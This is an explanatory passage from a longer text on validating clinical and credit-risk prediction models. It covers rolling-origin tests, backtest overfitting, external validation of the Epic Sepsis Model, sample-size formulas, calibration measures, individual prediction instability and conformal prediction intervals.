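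Medical statisticians and lenders disagree about whether to hold back a later period while building a model. Collins and colleagues recommend against it. If developers hold back the newest records, they build the model on patients and treatments that may be out of date, and if they hold back the oldest, they test it on records that are no longer relevant. This argument is persuasive for a hospital with a few hundred deaths to learn from. A lender with a hundred thousand borrowers loses much less by holding records back, and it needs to know how quickly its model loses accuracy. It can also test the model on the later period first and then rebuild it by the same procedure with the newest data included. The test result then applies to the procedure, as with cross-validation.

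A rolling-origin test, the standard historical test in economics and finance, covers several later periods, while a single out-of-time test covers only one. Suppose a lender has complete records for loans made from 2014 to 2024. At the start of 2018, it would have known full 12-month outcomes only for loans made by the end of 2016, so the tester fits the model to those loans and forecasts defaults on loans made in 2018. Repeating this with both dates moved forward a year at a time, through 2024, gives seven tests. Including loans from 2017 in the first test would be leakage, because some of their defaults had not happened by the start of 2018. Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem with time series, because it lets a model learn from days after the ones it forecasts.

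The seven scores show how much performance varies from year to year and whether it is declining. They provide less evidence about rare conditions. If only one of the seven years included a recession, the lender has a single example of how the model performs in a recession, however many loans it made that year.

### When the best of many models is only lucky

Developers often try many models on the same historical data and keep the one that does best, which can make even a careful rolling-origin test misleading. Suppose 100 models each forecast whether a share price will rise or fall the next day, and none has any skill. Over 250 trading days, each will be right about half the time, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically be right about 58% of the time. The following year, that model will probably be right only about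 half the time, even though no future information leaked into the test. Finance researchers call this backtest overfitting (a backtest is a test on historical data).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the probability of a lucky result by the number of models tried. A single model with no skill, chosen in advance, has about a 0.6% chance of being right 58% of the time. For 100 models, the corrected probability is 60%, so the best model's record could easily be luck. The Nykredit researchers used a refinement of this method. They had planned two comparisons between models, so in the random-split test they doubled the probability for the stronger result from 1% to 2%.

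Bonferroni is too strict when the models are near copies of each other, because 100 versions of one model amount to far fewer than 100 separate attempts. Finance has developed several alternatives:

- White's reality check, named after the economist Halbert White, resamples the history in blocks of neighboring days, after adjusting the results so that no model has a real advantage over a benchmark. Each time, the tester records the best model's apparent advantage. The real winner has to beat most of these lucky winners.
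- The deflated Sharpe ratio is for trading strategies. A Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe investment, divided by the variability of that return. The tester calculates the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce from the number of strategies tried, then estimates how likely it is that the winner's true ratio is above zero once that luck is taken into account.
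- The probability of backtest overfitting comes from cutting the history into, say, 16 blocks and choosing eight of them in every possible way, which gives 12,870 combinations. For each, the tester finds the best model on the chosen eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. If the winner falls in the bottom half more than 50% of the time, picking the best past performer is worse than picking at random.

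All of these tests depend on a complete record of the models the developer tried. A firm that reports three models and leaves out the 97 it discarded will get reassuring results from any of the tests. The problem also builds up when research groups all test on the same public loan data. The most dependable protection is to set aside data from a final period, which nobody looks at until the developer has chosen a model and which the tester then uses only once.

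### New places

When the data come from several hospitals or regions, developers can build a temporary model on all but one site, score it on the site left out, and repeat until each site has been left out once. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. It mainly shows how much scores vary between sites, which a random split across all sites would average away.

Collins and colleagues give the example of the ISARIC 4C model, which forecasts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. When researchers left out each British region in turn, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) report that it was also 0.77 in a separate data set of 8,239 London patients. But all these patients were in British hospitals early in the pandemic. Riley and colleagues argue that the model needs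 testing again now that patients are vaccinated. Leaving out regions can't show how well the model works for vaccinated patients.

A model that performs consistently within one country may not do so across several. Van Calster and colleagues describe a different covid-19 model, which forecasts death in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, and its average AUC was 0.77, almost the same as for ISARIC 4C. But they calculated that in a new setting the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the number forecast.

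External validation, which applies the finished model unchanged, is the most demanding of these designs. Riley and colleagues distinguish between testing a model on a population much like the original, which shows whether its performance is reproducible, and testing it on a deliberately different one, which shows whether it is transportable. A model that performs well in the similar population can still perform poorly in the different one.

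Scores usually fall in external validation, but the model is not always the cause. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to enroll similar people, who are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the choice of test patients. A hospital with a broader mix of patients might have seen a smaller drop. Many external validations use whatever data are convenient, and their results apply to the target population only to the extent that the people tested resemble it.

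### How many people a test needs

A test on the right people can still be too small to be useful. The simplest sample-size calculation uses the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E), where the expected number is the sum of the model's forecast probabilities. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts are right on average.

If n people each have a probability p of the outcome, the expected number of events is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the typical error as a proportion, which is approximately the standard error (SE) of the ratio's natural logarithm:

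SE of ln(O/E) ≈ √((1 − p) / (np))

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the rearranged version, which shows how many people a test needs:

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

Suppose 5% of borrowers default and the lender wants a standard error of 0.1. Then n = 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 1,900 borrowers, of whom about 95 will default. If exactly as many default as the model forecast, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of actual to forecast defaults runs from 0.82 to 1.22, so the true default rate could be 18% lower or 22% higher than the forecasts imply. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, or 7,600. If only 1% of borrowers default, a standard error of 0.1 requires 9,900 people but still only about 99 defaults, because the precision for rare outcomes depends almost entirely on the number of events.

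The result is close to the well-known rule of thumb in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the spread of its forecasts. They simulated 100 tests of a model whose probabilities were exactly right, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a forecast of 90%, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A hospital that ran only one of these tests could easily have rejected the model, even though its probabilities were correct.

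Other measures often need more data than the O/E ratio. With the same 1,900 borrowers and a true AUC of 0.75, the standard formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. Testers used to find the sample size needed to estimate the AUC with a given precision by trial and error, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows how to calculate it directly.

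Some performance measures can require far more patients than others. *Development and Validation of Multivariable Prediction Models*, a study of patients who had surgery for a broken hip, sets a minimum of 13,751 patients for its external validation, given that 5.8% die within 30 days. By the formulas above, its target for the O/E ratio needed about 270 patients and its target for the AUC about 2,400. The larger sample was needed to check whether the model's high forecasts were too high and its low forecasts too low.

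These formulas assume that each person's outcome is independent of the others'. Ten readings from one patient don't count as ten people, and 1,900 loans made just before the same factory closure contain less information than 1,900 loans from different towns and years.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

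The model's AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so sample size did not cause the shortfall. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays (6,971) but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians were already doing. Only 183 of the sepsis patients (7%) had not received antibiotics in time and were flagged by the model.

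According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sets of results differed because of how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Any random split of Epic's data would have used the same definition, so the problem emerged only when outsiders tested the tool with a different one.

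Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic objected to the researchers' low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. But a higher threshold would have made the model miss even more than 67% of cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. Epic also claimed a benefit, which is separate from accuracy, citing a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality among those with sepsis.

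Later tests mostly produced results similar to Michigan's. TechTarget reports that a review by Northwell Health researchers found an average AUC of 0.65 across external validations of the sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in test design, since Kamran and colleagues also got 0.47 at Michigan when they counted only the scores from before treatment began.

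The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. They set a separate threshold for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

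| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better. The first version, which kept running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. The second version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only the forecasts made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

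The table also shows that a result from one hospital may not hold at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to reach that level. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. The last column shows that these patients made up almost a third of all cases at Michigan, and a hospital can't expect useful warnings for them.

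All four health systems had refitted the model to their own past patients, so the study tested four related models, each on later patients at its own site. Strictly speaking, these were not external validations. Wong and colleagues point out that the study therefore can't show how well the model works without refitting.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff. They had refitted it to patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits and stays in 2024. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. A hospital comparing two published AUCs could therefore mistake a difference in definitions for a difference between models.

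The choice of patients mattered even more. More than two thirds of the people in this study went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. They are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, which raises the AUC. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The 2021 study included only hospital stays, so comparing its 0.63 with the newer figures exaggerates the improvement. The comparison by Wong and colleagues avoids this problem because both versions scored the same people.

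### Is external validation necessary, and is it enough?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is truly validated. Patients differ between hospitals, staff measure and record things differently, and both change over time, so each study shows only how a model performed in one place and period. Most of the evidence above supports them. EuroSCORE kept ranking patients well while its probabilities became very inaccurate, and the second Epic model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to achieve the same result at four health systems.

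But models vary a great deal in how well they perform in new settings. ISARIC 4C performed almost identically across British regions. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke Health, in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 visits. These models are better established than one that has failed elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues don't suggest otherwise, and they would call good results from dozens of varied sites reassuring. They advise measuring how much performance varies between sites, which is more useful to a hospital than labelling a model "validated" or "not validated".

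la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues, in *Don't be misled* (2024), go further and argue that external validation is often neither sufficient nor required before a model goes into use. The first half of this claim is easy to accept. MetroHealth's AUC of 0.92 would have given Michigan, where the AUC was 0.82, too rosy a picture.

A model's need for external validation depends on who will use it. Nykredit built its models for its own borrowers, and a test at a Spanish bank would provide little evidence of how they perform in Denmark. Similarly, Collins and colleagues say that a hospital model may not need immediate external validation if the development data are large and represent the target population well, and the internal testing was sound. They also criticize journals that demand external validation with every new model, because this encourages researchers to test on small or unsuitable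 data just to meet the requirement.

The Epic case is the best argument against skipping external validation. Epic's development data were extensive and its internal results looked good, but the outcome the model was trained to predict was flawed in a way that no internal test could detect. An external validation brings in new patients and new researchers, who may define the outcome differently. A lender that skips external validation because it will use the model only on its own customers still needs someone independent to question the outcome and the data.

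Others emphasize local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. Wong and colleagues recommend this for the second Epic model, and Van Calster and colleagues do so in general. It fits the evidence best, since Michigan could have learned to use a threshold of 14 only from a local test. Repeating the test also deals with change over time, which a single external validation does not.

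Small hospitals see too few cases to test a forecast quickly. Two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham, which are small and mostly serve rural areas, had 19 cases between them in five and a half months under the strictest of the three sepsis definitions. At that rate, the two together would need more than two years to collect the 95 events from the earlier calculation, and by then the patients, the staff's habits or the software might have changed. Hospitals like these have to rely mainly on results from similar hospitals, and can use their own few cases only to catch large errors.

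## Measuring accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so validators have to check its predicted probabilities separately, as the EuroSCORE case showed. Even accurate probabilities can leave a lot of doubt about any one person's outcome, and validators need other methods to measure that doubt.

### How well a model ranks people

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 borrowers, 150 of whom default. For simplicity, the model gives only three different forecasts. The last column shows these forecasts after a programming error has halved them.

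| Borrowers | Defaults | Share who defaulted | Original forecast | Halved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 30% |

To calculate the AUC, the tester pairs every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who did not, which makes 150 × 850 = 127,500 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the defaulter has the higher forecast, one half if the two forecasts are equal, and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to 99,750, so the AUC is 99,750 / 127,500 = 0.78.

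Lenders usually report the Gini coefficient instead:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

On the Gini scale, chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. The example has a Gini of 0.56. The Gini adds no information to the AUC, but a reader who confuses the two scales could mistake a good model for a poor one. For instance, Nykredit's AUC of 0.890 on later borrowers is equivalent to a Gini of 0.78.

Lenders also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible cut-off, the tester finds the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers with forecasts at or above it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For example, at a cut-off of 60%, the shares are 40% and 5%, a gap of 35 points. At 20%, they are 80% and 33%, a gap of 47 points. No other cut-off gives a larger gap, so the statistic is 0.47. It describes the model at the cut-off that best separates the two groups, which may not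 be the one the lender uses.

Halving the forecasts changes none of these measures, because the borrowers stay in the same order. But a lender that sets interest rates from the halved forecasts would expect 75 defaults and get 150. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example involving ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but surgeons who followed the model would withhold advanced surgery even from women at extremely high risk. Partly for this reason, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

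### Whether the probabilities are right

The simplest check, called calibration in the large, uses the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) from the previous section. The ratio is 1 for the original forecasts and 2 for the halved ones.

Statisticians often make the same comparison in log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. To find the calibration intercept, the tester fits a single number, a, to the test data:

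logit(actual probability) = a + logit(forecast)

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* explains that a positive calibration intercept means the forecasts are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high.

Forecasts can be right on average and still be too extreme. The calibration slope, b, measures this:

logit(actual probability) = a + b × logit(forecast)

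The ideal slope is 1. If the slope b is 0.5 and the intercept a is 0, people with a forecast of 90% have the outcome only 75% of the time, and people with a forecast of 10% have it 25% of the time. A slope below 1 is often a sign of overfitting. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are too close together.

Riley and colleagues show why testers need more than one of these numbers. They applied their model of death after a heart attack to 38,642 further patients, 2,716 of whom died. The O/E ratio was nearly perfect at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. Forecasts were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%, and those above 30% exceeded the actual risk by roughly 5 to 30 percentage points. The model might still be useful, because its forecasts were accurate between 5% and 10%, where treatment decisions are more likely to change, and doctors would probably treat a patient at 40% the same way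 as one at 60%.

A calibration curve shows such errors. It plots forecasts on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency of the outcome on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many researchers sort people by forecast into ten equal groups and plot one point for each group. In the heart attack test, nine of the ten points were at forecasts below 20%, and the tenth averaged everyone else at about 40%, which hid the worst errors. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a smooth curve to the individual records, with a confidence interval around it.

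They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a traditional check of whether the groups' observed outcome rates differ from the predicted rates by more than chance. Its result depends on the number of groups and the number of people. A badly calibrated model can pass in a small study, and a model with trivial errors can fail in a very large one.

The integrated calibration index is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal across everyone tested. For the heart attack model it was 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The average is this small because most of the patients had low forecasts, which were accurate. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) describes an alternative called C\*, the largest cumulative prediction error, which does not require the tester to choose a smoothing method.

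The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one measure:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect model scores 0. The score also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives everyone the average rate, r, scores r × (1 − r). The heart attack model scored 0.059 and ADNEX scored 0.133 in a test on 894 women, which seems to favor the heart attack model. But only 7% of the heart attack patients died, so forecasting 7% for everyone would have scored 0.065. Of the women, 49% had cancer, and forecasting 49% for everyone would have scored 0.25. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this:

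Scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r))

It is about 10% for the heart attack model and 47% for ADNEX. For the 1,000 borrowers, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Original forecasts | Halved forecasts | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0 |
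| Scaled Brier score | 21% | 11% | 100% |

Halving the forecasts doubled the O/E ratio but raised the Brier score by only 12%. Most of the Brier score comes from uncertainty about which borrowers will default, which remains even when every probability is right. Forecasts can therefore become badly calibrated while the Brier score changes only slightly.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). They asked whether each measure is proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot have a better expected score than the correct ones. They also asked whether each one either assesses statistical accuracy alone or properly accounts for the costs of errors, without mixing the two.

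Mean absolute error is not a proper measure for probability forecasts. Suppose a borrower's true risk of default is 20%. A forecast of 20% has an expected absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while a forecast of 0% has an expected error of only 0.2, so a lender would score better by ignoring the risk. The expected Brier score is better for the correct forecast, at 0.16 compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0%.

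Seventeen of the 32 measures met both criteria. The review calls four items essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the forecasts for people with and without the outcome, and a measure such as net benefit, which weighs false alarms against missed cases. It describes the O/E ratio, calibration slope and Brier score as sound but not essential. It advises against classification accuracy, the area under the precision–recall curve and several others. Only the F1 score failed both criteria. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged people who have the outcome) with recall (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags).

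ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer in the test on 894 women, so the researchers recalibrated it by refitting the intercept and slope. Surgeons often use a 10% risk of cancer as the threshold for advanced surgery, which means they treat a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as unnecessary advanced surgery.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
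| O/E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at the 10% threshold | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 at the 10% threshold | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The O/E ratio of exactly 1 proves little, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same women they used to calculate the ratio. Raising the probabilities pushed more women above 10%, which caught 13 more cancers and flagged 105 more women with benign tumors. Accuracy fell sharply because it counts every error equally. If a missed cancer is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the 13 extra cancers slightly outweigh the 105 extra false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would have picked the one with the worse probabilities.

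Not everyone accepts these recommendations. Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, argue that the AUC hides failures when an outcome is rare, and that researchers should routinely report precision, recall and F1. They built a model to predict which of 17,018 Brazilian covid-19 patients would need dialysis or similar treatment, and 9.5% of the patients did. The model's AUC was 0.928, but at a threshold of 50% it identified only 37% of the patients who needed treatment. Its accuracy was 91.0%, barely above the 90.5% achieved by predicting that nobody would need treatment.

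A high AUC does not guarantee that a model will catch many cases. But the dialysis model's low recall came largely from its 50% threshold, which left a patient with a 45% chance of needing dialysis unflagged. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the threshold, without changing the model. When Ventura and colleagues rebalanced the development data to include a larger share of dialysis cases, recall rose, precision fell and the AUC barely moved, much as if they had lowered the threshold. Precision and recall are informative when reported at a threshold doctors would use, and Van Calster and colleagues allow them as a supplement, but a high F1 at a 50% threshold is little evidence that the model is useful at 10%.

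The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between a model's yes-or-no classifications and the outcomes. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, considers it more informative than accuracy or F1 when one outcome is much more common than the other. The coefficient takes all four combinations of classification and outcome into account, but it can't be adjusted for how harmful a missed case would be. For the ADNEX model, it fell from 0.63 to 0.48 when the model's probabilities improved.

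Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that the Brier score and log loss should be more prominent. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a borrower defaults, the log loss is 2.3 for a forecast that gave default a 10% chance and 4.6 for one that gave it 1%, whereas the squared errors, which the Brier score averages, are 0.81 and 0.98. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. The most common measure was accuracy at two of the conferences and the AUC at the third, which specializes in health. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

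Flores and colleagues argue that the Brier score equals the average loss from errors over all possible decision thresholds, so it suits a tester who does not know which threshold users will choose. Critics had objected that this average includes thresholds no doctor would consider, so they developed a version that covers only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. Van Calster and colleagues disagree with them less than it seems, because they also regard the Brier score as convenient for comparing models on the same data. They prefer separate measures when judging one model, because a poor Brier score can result from either poor ranking or poor calibration.

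### Forecasts of quantities

Hospitals and lenders also forecast quantities, such as how long a patient will stay or how much a loan portfolio will lose. A single figure is of limited use for planning, so many models give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome a stated share of the time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If 90% intervals contain 170 of 200 patients' lengths of stay, their coverage is 85%. This 5-point shortfall is more than twice the standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

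Forecasts of extreme losses are harder to check because such losses are rare. Suppose a bank forecasts a loss that its actual daily loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, it should expect two or three losses above the forecast. Even if the forecasts are correct and the days are independent, five or more will occur by chance in about one year out of nine.

A model can achieve high coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals. A range of 0 to 365 days would contain nearly every hospital stay. Testers therefore report the average width as well, or use quantile loss, which scores a forecast of a particular percentile. If q is the forecast, y is the outcome and τ is the percentile as a fraction, then:

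Loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is less than q

If a model forecasts that 90% of similar patients will leave within 10 days, a patient who stays 14 days adds a loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while one who stays 6 days adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Raising the forecast by a day adds 0.1 to the loss for every patient who leaves within 10 days and subtracts 0.9 for every patient who stays longer. These increases and decreases balance when 90% of patients leave within the forecast time, so the true 90th percentile has the lowest expected loss.

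These scores need something to compare them with. A model might forecast the number of occupied beds on a ward tomorrow with an average error of 3 beds, while a naive forecast that repeats today's number has an average error of 2.5. The model's relative error is then 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, and anything above 1 is worse than the naive forecast. For seasonal data, a fairer naive forecast is the figure from the same day last week or the same month last year.

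Without this comparison, a forecast of prices can look much better than it is. Suppose a share price has a standard deviation of $20 over a year but typically moves by $1 a day. Forecasting that tomorrow's price will equal today's explains about 1 − 1²/20² = 99.75% of the variation in prices, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the price will rise.

### How stable one person's forecast is

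The development data are one of many samples a developer might have collected. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines instability as the difference between a person's forecast and the one they would have received from a model built on another sample of the same size. Two such models can have almost the same average accuracy but give the same person very different forecasts.

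Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much a person's forecast changes when a model is rebuilt on new data. They built each of several models 100 times, using a fresh sample of simulated data each time, and applied every version to the same 10,000 people. With 500 records per sample, all the models classified between 72% and 74% of people correctly on average. The table shows how much the forecasts varied for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. Each figure is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a person's forecasts.

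| Model | 500 records per sample | 5,000 records per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 8 points |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 39 points | 13–15 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49 points | 13–15 points |

With the small samples, the larger network could give the same person a forecast of 20% or 69%. This was an extreme case, because the network had 33,841 adjustable numbers and only 500 records to fit them to, with five inputs each. But even with ten times as much data, its forecasts varied more than those of logistic regression and were no more accurate.

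Miller and Blume also kept the data fixed and changed only the random numbers that start and guide a neural network's training. With 500 records, the forecasts varied by 11 to 14 points. They describe this as comparable to the effect of changing the data, although in this group it was only a little over a quarter as large. The variation is still troubling because neither the patient nor the evidence had changed.

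They measured the effect on decisions by the flip rate, which is how often two versions of a model put the same person on different sides of the threshold. If 70 of 100 versions put a patient above the threshold and 30 put the patient below it, 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%. Flips were common only close to the threshold. In real heart attack data with a threshold of 7%, the neural networks' forecasts varied most for high-risk patients, but much of that variation was too far above the threshold to change the decision.

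Different types of model can also give the same person different probabilities even when they have the same AUC. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models to estimate whether patients with leg symptoms had a deep vein thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. All five used the same six inputs and data from 6,087 patients, 19% of whom had a clot. Three of the models had AUCs of 0.84: ordinary logistic regression, a neural network and ridge regression, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. For one patient, they gave probabilities of 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8% respectively. The threshold for ruling out a clot was 2%, so the choice of model would have determined whether that patient needed further tests.

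Some of this disagreement came from poor calibration. The ridge model gave every patient at least 2%, so it could not rule out a clot in anyone. According to the reported figures, the neural network underestimated the risk for the patients it put below 2%, since about 5% of them had a clot. Its calibration plot nevertheless looked good overall. Yusufujiang and colleagues scored the models on their own development data, so they could not show which would do best on new patients. An out-of-sample test with enough patients near 2% could have eliminated some of the models.

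It cannot always settle the matter, because two models can both be well calibrated and still disagree about a person. Suppose a lender has four equally large groups of borrowers with these default rates:

| | Large debts | Small debts |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 45% | 25% |
| High income | 25% | 5% |

Two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUC can give the same person different forecasts, because calibration compares forecasts with frequencies among people who share a forecast, and different models group people differently. For example, one such model might use only income and forecast a 35% risk of default for people with low incomes and 15% for people with high incomes. Another might use only debts and forecast 35% for people with large debts and 15% for people with small ones. A borrower with a low income and small debts would then get 35% from the first model and 15% from the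 second, so a lender with a threshold of 20% would refuse the loan if it used the first and approve it if it used the second. A model with both inputs would give this borrower 25%, but some further input could divide that group again.

Developers can check stability without much extra work. Bootstrap correction already requires them to rebuild the model hundreds of times, so they only need to save each person's forecasts and count how many cross the threshold. Using a larger development sample or averaging the forecasts from many versions of the model reduces the variation. Miller and Blume recommend favoring the more stable model when two are about equally accurate. This is sensible, but stability isn't worth much by itself, because a model that forecasts the average rate for everybody is almost perfectly stable and can't distinguish one patient from another.

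### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds intervals with a guaranteed average coverage to almost any model. In the simplest version, a developer who wants 90% intervals for length of stay would proceed as follows:

1. Fit the model to some of the patients and set others aside, say 99 of them.
2. Forecast the length of stay for each of the 99 and record how many days the forecast was off, in either direction.
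3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 4 days.
4. For each new patient, add and subtract 4 days. A forecast of 6 days becomes an interval of 2 to 10 days.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If a new patient comes from the same population as the 99, that patient's error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true length of stay. The argument holds even for a bad model, which just produces wide intervals, but it fails if new patients differ from those set aside.

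For yes-or-no outcomes, the developer replaces the error in days with 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If the value in the chosen position is 0.7, the method gives each new borrower the set of outcomes with a forecast probability of at least 30%. A borrower with a 20% forecast of default gets the set "no default", and one with a 40% forecast gets "default or no default". A loan officer would learn more from the 40% itself, if it is well calibrated, so conformal prediction is more useful for quantities and for outcomes with many categories.

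The 90% coverage is an average over people and can hide large differences between them. If 90% of patients are routine cases whose intervals have 95% coverage, and the other 10% are complicated cases whose intervals have 45% coverage, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the intervals miss the true value for more than half of the complicated cases, where a reliable interval matters most. Rare outcomes make the problem worse. If 5% of borrowers default, assigning every borrower the prediction set "no default" gives 95% coverage but misses every default.

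The guarantee also holds only on average over the groups of patients the developer could have set aside. With one particular group of 99, the true coverage can easily be 85% or 95%. The standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 patients and about 1 point with 999.

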